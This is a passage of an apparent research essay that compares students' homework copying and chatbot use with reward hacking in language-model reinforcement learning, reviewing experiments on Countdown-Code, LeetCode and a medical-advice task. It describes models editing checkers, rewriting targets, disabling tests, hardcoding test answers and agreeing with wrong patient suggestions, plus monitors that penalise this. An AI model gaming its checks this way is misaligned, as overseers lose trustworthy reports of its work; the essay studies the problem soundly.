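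Suppose a student scores 70% on both the homework and the exam. If the same student had looked up the homework answers and scored 95%, they would be counted in the 55% even with the same exam score. More copying could therefore produce the whole increase without any student learning less. To detect missed learning, Glass and Kang would need to know how well the same students would have done on the exam without copying.

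In the last two years of the study, the researchers asked students how they did their homework. Those who looked up the answers were much more likely to do worse on the exams than on the homework, but this comparison has the same flaw, because looking up answers inflates homework scores. Rutgers' *A Quick Google Search May Help Homework but Harms Grades* reports that students who looked answers up online also scored half to a full letter grade lower on exams. That difference doesn't depend on homework scores, though these students may have been less prepared or less interested to begin with.

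Glass also says there that smartphones played a causal role, because they spread over the same years and no other explanation is plausible. The evidence for this is weak. Nobody asked the students about copying until the last two years of the study, and as the Fordham Institute points out, the survey didn't distinguish looking something up on a phone from finding it in the textbook. The data also came from a course on learning and memory until 2011 and from one on cognition after that. Dunbar (2020), in *Study Suggests Smartphone Use Renders Homework and Memory Retention Less Effective*, quotes Glass and Kang as acknowledging that they didn't investigate whether difficult questions, multitasking or time pressure influenced the decision to look up an answer.

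The timing of the test may matter too. Dunbar reports that students who copied did no worse on tests taken soon after the homework but did worse on later ones. On this account, copying mainly affected how long students remembered an answer.

### What happened when copying became rarer

If copying causes students to fail, reducing it should reduce failures. At MIT, copying fell from about 11% of online problems to less than 3% over three years as the physics courses changed, and the overall failure rate fell at the same time. The largest fall in copying came when the mechanics course replaced lectures and recitations with a format that gave students more contact with teachers and had fewer than 20 students per staff member. In the electricity and magnetism course, copying halved again after the department made the software harder to copy from and replaced pass/no-record grading with letter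 grades. Instructors also warned students that copying could damage their grades.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the decline in copying could have contributed. In fall 2003, 20% of students copied more than 30% of their problems. Suppose that they failed at three times the rate of everyone else, and that ending their copying would have brought their failure rate down to the same level as everyone else's. Failures would then have fallen by

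$$1 - \frac{1}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 3} = 29\%.$$

This estimate is close to the most that stopping these students from copying could be expected to achieve, because it assumes that copying explains all their excess risk. Even a fall smaller than 29% wouldn't show that copying was responsible, since closer contact with teachers could have improved learning by itself, and letter grades may have given students more reason to study.

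Students who stop copying don't necessarily start studying. In *Why is cheating wrong?*, Bouville (2008) argues that some will do the work to keep their grades up, while others will accept lower grades to avoid extra work. Similarly, closing a loophole in RLVR doesn't help a model learn from problems it never solves.

### When the skipped work would have taught little

Students who copy homework can miss out only on what doing it would have taught them. In *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes*, Kontur and Terry (2013) found that homework seemed to help only some students in a required physics course on electricity and magnetism at the US Air Force Academy, which used the same online homework system as MIT. They divided students from five semesters into four groups by their grades in earlier calculus and mechanics courses, then compared homework completion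 with exam scores within each group.

In the strongest group, students who did more homework tended to do better on the exams. In the two weakest groups, students who did more homework did worse in all five semesters, and the relationship was statistically significant in four of the five semesters in each group. Among the weakest students in fall 2010, every additional ten points of homework completion was associated with about 1.6 fewer points on the exams.

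Copying could produce this pattern, because a student who copies every answer completes the homework but gets little practice. To test this, Kontur and Terry first looked at how long students in the two weakest groups took per problem in fall 2010. Only two students averaged less than three minutes, the cutoff they took from the MIT research, and both scored above their group's average on the exams. Kontur and Terry then removed everyone who had completed more than 90% of the homework, in case copiers were concentrated among them. The negative relationship hardly changed. They therefore rejected copying as the explanation.

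Both tests could miss a lot of copying. An average under three minutes identifies only students who copy nearly everything. A student who copied half the problems in one minute each and spent 20 minutes on each of the others would average more than ten minutes. A student could also copy regularly without completing 90% of the homework. Kontur and Terry acknowledge that their problems came from the textbook, so students could also work on them before opening them online. They conclude that either few of these students copied or the timing test doesn't work in this setting. Timing also had limited success in *Measuring the level of homework answer copying during COVID-19 induced remote instruction* (2021), which compared 42 students who said they had done their physics homework themselves with the rest of the class and found significant differences in timing on only 3 of 26 problems.

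Kontur and Terry suggest that the homework may have overloaded weaker students, who then learned incorrect ways of solving problems. They also suggest that learning about magnetism may have confused students about electricity, since the negative relationship first appeared on the exam that introduced magnetism. They didn't test either idea directly. Students who felt unprepared may also have responded by doing more homework, in which case the homework might have done no harm. The study doesn't support the view that copying caused the poor results, but it can't rule out that copying contributed. It also gives reason not to assume that students miss out on learning every time they copy a problem.

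Research on tutoring software comes closer to reward hacking, because students can exploit how the software responds. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short lesson on scatterplots. Some students gamed the software by asking for hints until it gave them the answer, or by entering 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepted one. Observers watched each student for 20 seconds at a time, about eight times on average. Students who were seen gaming more often tended to score lower on a test after the lesson, even after accounting for their pre-test scores and general achievement. Chatting, staring into space and other distractions had no significant relationship with scores on the later test.

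The students who gamed most often knew very little at the start, so Baker and colleagues also compared them with non-gamers who had similarly low pre-test scores:

| Students | Number | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, similarly low pre-test score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never gamed, all students | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The frequent gamers improved by 36 points, so they didn't lose skill, but non-gamers who started at about the same level improved by 61. This fits missed learning, although with only eight frequent gamers the difference in final scores could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The label is also uncertain, because each student was observed about eight times and one or two sightings of gaming could be enough to make someone a frequent gamer.

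Baker and colleagues propose two explanations. Students who game may care more about finishing than about understanding, which could make them learn less even when they aren't gaming. If so, preventing the gaming might not help. Alternatively, students may game on the steps they find hardest. Each instance would then replace practice the student particularly needed, which would explain how gaming could do so much damage while taking up only 3% of class time.

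*Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system…* notes that several earlier studies, including some by Baker, found gaming that did not harm learning. In some cases it may even have helped, because students who skipped to the final hint used the answer there as a worked example. The effect should also depend on which step a student games. Guessing through a mastered step saves time and loses little practice, whereas guessing on an unfamiliar step removes the chance to learn it. In GRPO, the equivalent of a mastered step is a problem that the model solves in every rollout, from which it would have learned nothing anyway.

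## Students given shortcuts at random: what experiments found

The MIT students who copied homework also tended to start it late, so they might have done worse even without copying. If researchers assign the shortcut at random, students who start late or care little about the course will be about equally common in both groups. A large difference in later test scores then probably comes from the shortcut.

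Researchers can randomly choose who is offered a shortcut but can seldom make people take it, so most trials measure the average effect of having it available. When researchers compare people who used the shortcut in different ways, they lose the benefit of randomisation, because those people chose how to use it.

### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

In most of the recent trials, the shortcut is a chatbot that can supply the answer. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). The school had already placed students in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the main analysis left out. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions.

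The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023 and covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades.

The groups differed only during the practice period. One group had the textbook and their notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that usually gave the solution when asked. The last group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

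The scores below are out of 100. For each of the two chatbot groups, the score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10 points). The chatbot that gave hints more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. Practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look very successful. Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done better on the exam.

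Students using the plain chatbot were apparently copying its answers without following the solutions. Their most common message to it was a request for the answer. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its simple arithmetic errors, which high-school students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did. In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers also checked whether the chatbot had done harm by teaching students wrong methods. They found no sign that students did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning.

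The trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the chatbot that gave hints also had the correct solutions. But if wrong solutions did no extra harm on the exam, that chatbot's access to correct ones is unlikely to explain much of the difference in exam scores.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

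According to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, the group with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without one averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The group with the assistant didn't finish significantly faster, because some participants spent a long time writing questions to it.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. During the task, the median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing them taught participants much of what the quiz tested.

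They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Participants | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
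| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows got their code the same way, but only those in the first row then tried to understand it. Whether participants pasted the assistant's code or typed it out themselves made little difference to their scores. These results suggest that effort spent understanding the code matters more than effort spent producing it. However, the groups are tiny, and the programmers who asked better questions may already have been more curious or more capable.

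### How far the manner of use can mislead

This kind of self-selection is visible in a larger study. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments. Participants solved a series of problems with or without an AI assistant that had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

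In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but not those in the AI group who had got their answers from the assistant. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before the practice, and the gap was smaller, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

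In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Neither of these groups had practised with AI, so AI can hardly explain the difference. More likely, able or motivated people tended to refuse the help, even though the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems they solved beforehand. Such differences between people could also explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers, so these results aren't clear evidence that answers do harm and hints don't.

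In the randomised comparison, access to AI lowered the average score by 6 points. If all of that loss fell on the 61% who mainly asked for answers, they lost an average of about 10 points. This estimate is more reliable than the 24-point loss found by comparing them with the people who refused help.

Liu and colleagues also found that people who had used AI were more likely to skip problems afterwards, though in the second experiment the difference could be due to chance. Nobody was paid for correct answers, so some participants may have been able to solve the problems but no longer willing to try. That would be closer to displaced skill than to missed learning. But skipping explains only part of the gap, because the AI group also did worse on the problems that people attempted. In the first experiment, the AI group got 71% of those right and the control group 83%. The figures were 79% and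 83% in the second experiment, and 83% and 90% in the third.

### What the wider evidence adds

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of the causal evidence on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence, and 42 of those studied tools for students. The number is low partly because the standard is strict. Of the 868 papers added for the latest update, 201 used a randomised trial or a comparable design, but only 32 met the standard. A language model did the first round of screening, so the reviewers may also have missed some good studies.

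Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than students who use it to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects. In a trial by Barcaui, 85 business students in Brazil prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. But tools meant to support learning often made no difference. In a trial with 6,997 American students in grades 6 to 8, an AI tutor slowed mathematics practice and didn't improve their overall scores on a later test.

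Other trials found that AI helped. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although this smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The first result may be somewhat inflated, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the test. Excluding those who admitted doing so reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations.

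They also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI. Bastani and colleagues' plain chatbot had a negative effect of about the same size. The 14 studies covered very different tools, some designed for teaching, so their average is weak evidence of what happens when students just take the answer.

The fixed study time may partly explain the good result among the undergraduates. Most used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. By contrast, Barcaui's students stopped working sooner, as did many of the AI users in Strömberg and colleagues' study. Skipping part of a task reduces learning less if the student spends the time saved on the same material.

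A few of the undergraduates had AI do the work for them. Their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but they scored no higher a week later when they wrote another essay alone. They made up 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, so this is weak evidence.

### When seeing the answer teaches

Beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems themselves, which educational psychologists call the worked-example effect. The usual explanation is that searching for a solution leaves beginners little attention to notice why it works. The advantage of worked solutions fades as people get better, and solving problems then becomes more useful.

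Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, found a benefit from giving answers early. They taught 199 American college students when to combine words and pictures in teaching materials. After each attempt at a practice task, one group got the correct answer with an explanation. The other group got encouragement and hints first, and got the answer only if they kept struggling. Adjusted for prior knowledge, final test scores averaged 11.24 out of 20 for the group given answers immediately and 10.40 for the group given hints first. Students in the hints-first group more often submitted three or more answers to a task, and students who did so often tended to score lower. Cao and colleagues suspect these students were guessing.

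This seems to contradict the Turkish trial, where students did better with the chatbot that held back answers. The difference may be that Cao and colleagues' students had to attempt each task before they saw the answer, whereas the Turkish students could ask for it straight away. Research on older tutoring software shows a similar contrast. Some students use the final hint, which contains the answer, as a worked example, but Cao and colleagues cite studies in which students who went straight to that hint learned less.

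Making people try first may not be enough to protect their learning, though. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) reports a trial in a data science course where students wrote hints to help others find errors in code. Among students with similar prior knowledge, the average score on a later test was 5.67 for those who got AI help only after writing their own hint, 4.75 for those who could use AI immediately, and 5.70 for those without it. The comparison included only 55 students, and Walker and colleagues report no significant difference.

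Whether an answer comes with an explanation also seems to matter. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 122 high-school students in which a chatbot that showed step-by-step reasoning improved performance more than one that gave only the solution. In the programming experiments in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), students who asked for more explanations later solved a larger share of the problems on the topics they had covered, while those who asked for more solutions solved a smaller share. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a randomised study of 274 people in which help written by ChatGPT improved mathematics learning compared with no help.

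But an explanation only helps someone who studies it. The plain chatbot in the Turkish trial typically gave students a whole solution, which was often something like a worked example. If they had studied these solutions, they should have learned less from those with faulty reasoning than from the correct ones, but their exam scores showed no sign of this. Students seem to learn from a shortcut when it contains the reasoning and they work through it, for example by comparing it with their own attempt.

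Many exploits in reinforcement learning don't meet the first of these conditions. For example, a model that disables a test produces no solution to the original problem, so the rollout contains nothing like a worked example.

Learners may also learn as much as others if they do enough of the remaining work themselves. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who could have AI write code did no worse than those who couldn't when they later programmed without it. They also had to modify code by hand, which may have given them enough practice.

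### Why few trials can show lost skill

Most of these trials can detect missed learning but not lost skill, because their participants are still learning the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that even professionals can be in this position, such as programmers learning an unfamiliar library. None of Shen and Tamkin's participants had used Trio before, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. The Turkish students had already covered their topics in class, so they could have got worse. But Bastani and colleagues compared their exam scores with those of other students, not with their own earlier scores on the same topics.

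Scores earned with an AI's help include the AI's work, so a drop when the AI is removed isn't evidence of lost skill. Liu and colleagues' second experiment allows a better comparison because everyone also took a test without help before the practice. Between that test and the final problems, the share solved fell by 11 percentage points among participants who had mainly asked the AI for answers and rose by 1 point in the control group. But the share of problems the first group skipped also rose by 11 points, so giving up, rather than lost skill, could account for most or all of the fall. The two sets of problems were also different, and participants started the final set only minutes after losing access to the AI.

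Better evidence would come from people already skilled at a task who use a shortcut long enough to get out of practice. Contractor and Reyes mention one trial with experienced professionals, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

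## Training experiments with a planted loophole

Researchers can train a language model twice from the same starting point, once with a loophole and once without. This lets them distinguish missed learning, displaced skill and lost skill in a single experiment. But most researchers who plant loopholes want to know how exploiting starts or how to stop it, so they often leave out one of the comparisons needed to tell the three apart.

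### Which models learn to exploit

In Countdown-Code, a puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues built, a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic, using each exactly once. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for its answer, and another with the program that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by changing the puzzle or the checker. The true reward instead tests the answer against the original numbers and target.

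Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on 4,000 of these puzzles. With reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the loophole. The researchers then added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, a common step in which a model learns to imitate another model's answers. They collected answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the checker. O4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2% of these answers, fewer than 200, were exploits.

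The fine-tuned models still rarely exploited the loophole at first. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had both resisted before, came to exploit it in 80–90% of rollouts. Llama-3.1-8B never did, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues also ran a test that fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 answers and varied only the share of exploits. All three small models tested started exploiting sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%, so the examples themselves made exploiting more likely. This may be because GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if one appears in a rollout, and a model that has imitated a few exploits will produce one sooner.

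A model can learn an exploit without seeing examples of it if the exploit is easy enough to find. *Steering RL Training* describes a LeetCode experiment in which Qwen3-4B had no examples. Before training, the model attempted the exploit so rarely that an attempt would have appeared only about once every four steps, yet exploits still came to dominate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour when they trained models on LeetCode and Countdown-Code in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. Exploits made up 24% of Qwen3-4B's rollouts on LeetCode at step 80, and 25% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's rollouts on Countdown-Code at about step 32.

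*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports very different results with larger models from the same family, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. EleutherAI wrote about 750 programming problems with 26 types of loophole. The models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily generalize exploits from one problem to another, and its fine-tuning experiments support this. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 types of exploit, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, exploited about 25% of problems with new types of loophole without being asked to, while Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%.

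But Qwen3-4B quickly learned to exploit the loophole on LeetCode, where one trick works on every problem, so the variety of loopholes probably matters too. EleutherAI's models had to find many different tricks, so a trick that worked on one problem was less useful on the next.

The difficulty of the honest task also affects whether a model learns to exploit the loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated their LeetCode experiment with ten runs per condition and 400 training steps. The untrained model solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set of the same size. The model learned to exploit the loophole in every run on the standard set, but in 60% of runs on the easier set. Exploiting also started about 70 steps later on average with the easier set, because training could reinforce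 more honest successes before the model found the exploit.

### True reward while the loophole stays open

Khalifa and colleagues recorded the true reward throughout training. It levelled off as exploiting began in the two models that learned to exploit the loophole without fine-tuning. It fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which learned to exploit the loophole only after fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues call this decline "unlearning".

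By the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the loophole in 85% of its sampled answers, so it can have solved at most 15% of the puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model hardly used the loophole and solved about 78%. This is strong evidence that exploits also replace correct solutions, because a model that could solve 78% of the puzzles and exploited only on the rest would have an exploit rate of about 22%.

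But the true reward doesn't measure whether the exploiting model can still solve the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues print one answer in which the model tried a few combinations, gave up, changed the checker and left the expression blank. A blank answer gets a true reward of zero whether or not the model could have solved the puzzle with more effort. To find out, the researchers would have to give the model the same puzzles with a checker it can't edit.

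How a model exploits the loophole may affect how much of the skill it keeps using. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct always changed the target to match an expression it had worked out, which still takes correct arithmetic but skips the harder part of the puzzle, finding a combination that reaches a given number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always changed the checker. This difference could explain why the 3B model's true reward levelled off while the 7B model's fell. But the models also differ in size, and only the 7B model had gone through fine-tuning.

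Khalifa and colleagues also tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of exploits rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exploiting therefore carried over to other tasks. But because these figures exclude solutions that failed the visible tests, they don't measure whether the models had become worse programmers.

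True reward is even harder to interpret when it starts near zero. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models for 500 steps on hard problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The checker that supplied the reward had loopholes. A stricter checker, used only for measurement, blocked the known exploits. When the instructions described the loopholes, all four models passed the reward checker more and more often, while their pass rate on the strict checker stayed near zero. Telling the models not to exploit the loopholes delayed and reduced the exploitation but didn't prevent it.

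The models clearly learned to exploit the loophole and didn't learn to program, but the exploiting may not be why. They rarely solved these problems to begin with, so they might have learned little even with a perfect checker. Hu and colleagues didn't train any models with the strict checker, so there is no loophole-free baseline. The experiment also couldn't have shown a loss of skill, because the pass rate started near zero and had almost no room to fall.

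In the other version, the models had read about the testing software during earlier training, and the instructions didn't mention exploiting it. The two Qwen models sometimes passed the strict checker, but mainly by writing programs that stored the answers to particular test cases. The strict checker accepted these programs because it used the same test cases as the reward. Even a score that researchers keep out of training can overstate a model's skill if it relies on the same tests as the reward.

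### Accuracy after the loophole closes

The LeetCode experiments come closer to measuring skill, because the researchers also tested the models on problems without the loophole.

In the original experiment, Qwen3-4B solved about 12% of the test problems before training. After 200 steps of training with the loophole, it interfered with the tests on about 93% of the problems that still had the loophole. This includes 79% on which it exploited the loophole and 14% on which it interfered but its program was correct anyway. So it still wrote correct programs at least as often as before training.

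The model submits this exploit alongside a program in the same answer, so the exploit doesn't replace the program. Once the exploit works reliably, good and bad programs earn the same reward, and the main harm is the loss of training signal. In some runs, correct programs also became rarer towards the end, which *Steering RL Training* describes as the model "un-learning to give a correct response at all". That observation comes from problems with the loophole open, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the Countdown-Code results. Two other versions of the loophole, in which the prompt included some of the tests, seemed to affect accuracy on loophole-free problems far more, but each was run only once.

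The 2026 experiment shows more clearly how much the model failed to learn. In some runs, Wong and colleagues used another language model as a monitor and penalised answers that it flagged as exploits. With one monitor, most runs still exploited the loophole. Their average accuracy on loophole-free problems was 12.7%, slightly above the untrained model's and far below the loophole-free baseline's. With a more capable monitor, fewer runs exploited the loophole and the average was 19.4%. Qwen3-4B could therefore learn a good deal from these problems, and the runs that mostly exploited the loophole missed nearly all of that learning, though they didn't leave the model worse than it was at the start.

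The monitor complicates this comparison because it also penalised some honest answers, which can limit learning by itself. Models trained with a different type of monitor, which read their internal activity, ended up performing slightly worse than the untrained model. That could be a small loss of skill or a side effect of the penalties.

Wu and Tang got similar results without a monitor. Their Qwen3-4B exploited on 79% of LeetCode problems when it could alter the tests, and solved 11.5% when it couldn't alter them. When they reduced the reinforcement for exploits, it solved 20.1%. For Qwen3-8B, the solve rates were 14.0% and 24.5%. Wu and Tang give no score for untrained Qwen3 models, and their test problems may differ from those of Wong and colleagues. Still, both experiments suggest that a Qwen3-4B that exploits the loophole ends up solving about as many problems as it did before training,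 roughly seven or eight percentage points below what it could have reached.

Comparing accuracy only at the start and end of training can miss gains that were later lost. Wong and colleagues put the model's success rate at about 35% when exploiting broke out, up from 20% on the training problems at the start. Some of that improvement may be specific to those problems. But if the model also got better at new ones, later training must have erased that gain, since final accuracy was close to the starting level. In that case, exploiting would have undone progress as well as prevented more. Researchers could check this by saving copies of the model before and after exploiting breaks out and testing them on loophole-free problems.

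Even when the model came to exploit the loophole, runs on easier problems ended with accuracy about 4 points higher than runs on the standard problems. Wong and colleagues think the easier problems helped preserve what the model knew. The model also had longer to learn honestly before exploiting took over, and easier problems may teach it more. Exploiting had less time to do damage in these runs, but this is less likely to explain the difference, because accuracy hardly changed when Wong and colleagues extended them from 400 to 800 steps.

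### A fall to 1.2%

The two models with the lowest accuracies, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, are the ones in which Wu and Tang first studied exploiting. The models' early tampering failed because the tests they wrote still checked the answers. Their later tests checked nothing, so the exploit that became dominant needed no programming skill beyond writing code that runs.

After training, Phi-4-mini-instruct exploited the loophole on 99.9% of the LeetCode problems where it was available, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did so on 78.9%. Wu and Tang then took away the models' access to the tests and measured their accuracy on LeetCode and two sets of easier problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The baseline models had trained without access to the tests.

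| Problems without a loophole | Phi baseline | Exploiting Phi | Llama baseline | Exploiting Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 15.2% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| HumanEval | 68.2% | 57.3% | 48.7% | 43.2% |
| MBPP | 52.4% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 40.2% |

The exploiting models did worse than the baselines on all three sets. The gap is largest on LeetCode, where the exploiting Phi model solved 1.2% of the problems, less than a tenth as many as its baseline. Wu and Tang give no scores for the untrained models, so much of this gap could be skill the exploiting model never learned rather than skill it lost.

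The exploiting Phi model could probably still program, because its score was 92% lower than the baseline's on LeetCode but only 16% lower on HumanEval and 8% lower on MBPP. It may have kept tampering on problems that resemble the training set, in which case its LeetCode score of 1.2% underestimates its skill. Alternatively, training may have slightly weakened its programming overall, which would matter most on medium and hard LeetCode problems because they were already near the limit of what it could do. Reading the failed answers would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model was still tampering, many of its programs would contain no serious attempt to solve the problem.

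It is also unclear why Qwen3-4B still solved 11.5% of LeetCode problems while the Phi model that exploited the loophole solved so few. Wu and Tang chose Phi and Llama because they predate the widespread use of RLVR, whereas Qwen3 models had already been through reinforcement learning. Skills strengthened by earlier reinforcement learning may be harder to erode, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

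### An exploit that pays less than a correct answer

In the coding experiments, an exploit earned as much as a correct solution. Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on a task where the exploit earned less. The model answered patients' medical questions, each ending with a suggestion from the patient that was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5.

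The model learned to agree with wrong suggestions more often. Wong and colleagues reduced this by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of the loophole-free baseline, by using better monitors and easier training questions. Stopping the exploit didn't improve skill, which they measured as accuracy on questions without any suggestion. That accuracy fell by 1.2 points with one monitor and didn't change with the other.

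If exploiting the loophole had eroded much of the model's medical skill, accuracy should have risen once the exploiting stopped, unless the monitors themselves did some harm. The result probably differs from the coding tasks because a correct answer still has a higher advantage than an exploit in the same group, so training continues to favour correct answers even when exploits are common.

### Practice at exploiting

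Exploiting loopholes could also build skill, which is easiest to look for in models that have practised many different exploits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two much larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of programming tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to exploit the loopholes without being told they existed. The researchers tested whether this would make the models misbehave in other ways and found almost no sign of it. They didn't report how well the models could program afterwards.

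In environments they hadn't trained on, the trained models tried exploits more often than the untrained models did, and succeeded more often. But they frequently tried the first exploit that came up and then stopped, and they missed loopholes that Yudelson and Ivanov considered obvious. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks and had only a limited ability to find new ones. If practice at exploiting carries over so unevenly even to other exploits, it probably does little to improve honest programming.

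In most of the rollouts where GPT-OSS-120b cheated, it reasoned about how to solve the problem before it looked for an exploit. But GRPO gives the whole rollout a single advantage, so a successful exploit reinforces that earlier reasoning whether it was good or bad. This is a poor substitute for training that rewards only good reasoning.

EleutherAI didn't measure ability after exploiting became common either, since its reinforcement learning runs never produced a high rate of it. It scored answers with both a secure verifier and an exploitable one. In the run it shows, the gap between the two scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier missed. Most of the increase in reward therefore seems to have come from better programs, as expected when exploiting is rare.

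The table compares what these experiments can show. "Open" means that the loophole was still available when the researchers measured skill.

| Model | Task and study | Exploit rate after training | Loophole during the skill test | Harm that the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues | About 60% | Open | True reward levelled off; type of harm unclear |
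| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning | Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues | 85% | Open | Displaced or lost skill |
| Qwen3-4B | LeetCode, *Steering RL Training* | 79% | Open for the 14% of answers that were correct but tampered with the tests | No fall in correct programs from the untrained level |
| Qwen3-4B with a weak monitor | LeetCode, Wong and colleagues | Most runs exploited | Closed | Missed learning, with little or no lost skill |
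| Qwen3-4B | LeetCode, Wu and Tang | 79% | Closed | Probably missed learning |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | LeetCode, Wu and Tang | 99.9% | Closed | Worse than baseline; missed learning, lost skill or a lasting habit |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LeetCode, Wu and Tang | 78.9% | Closed | Worse than baseline; missed learning, lost skill or a lasting habit |
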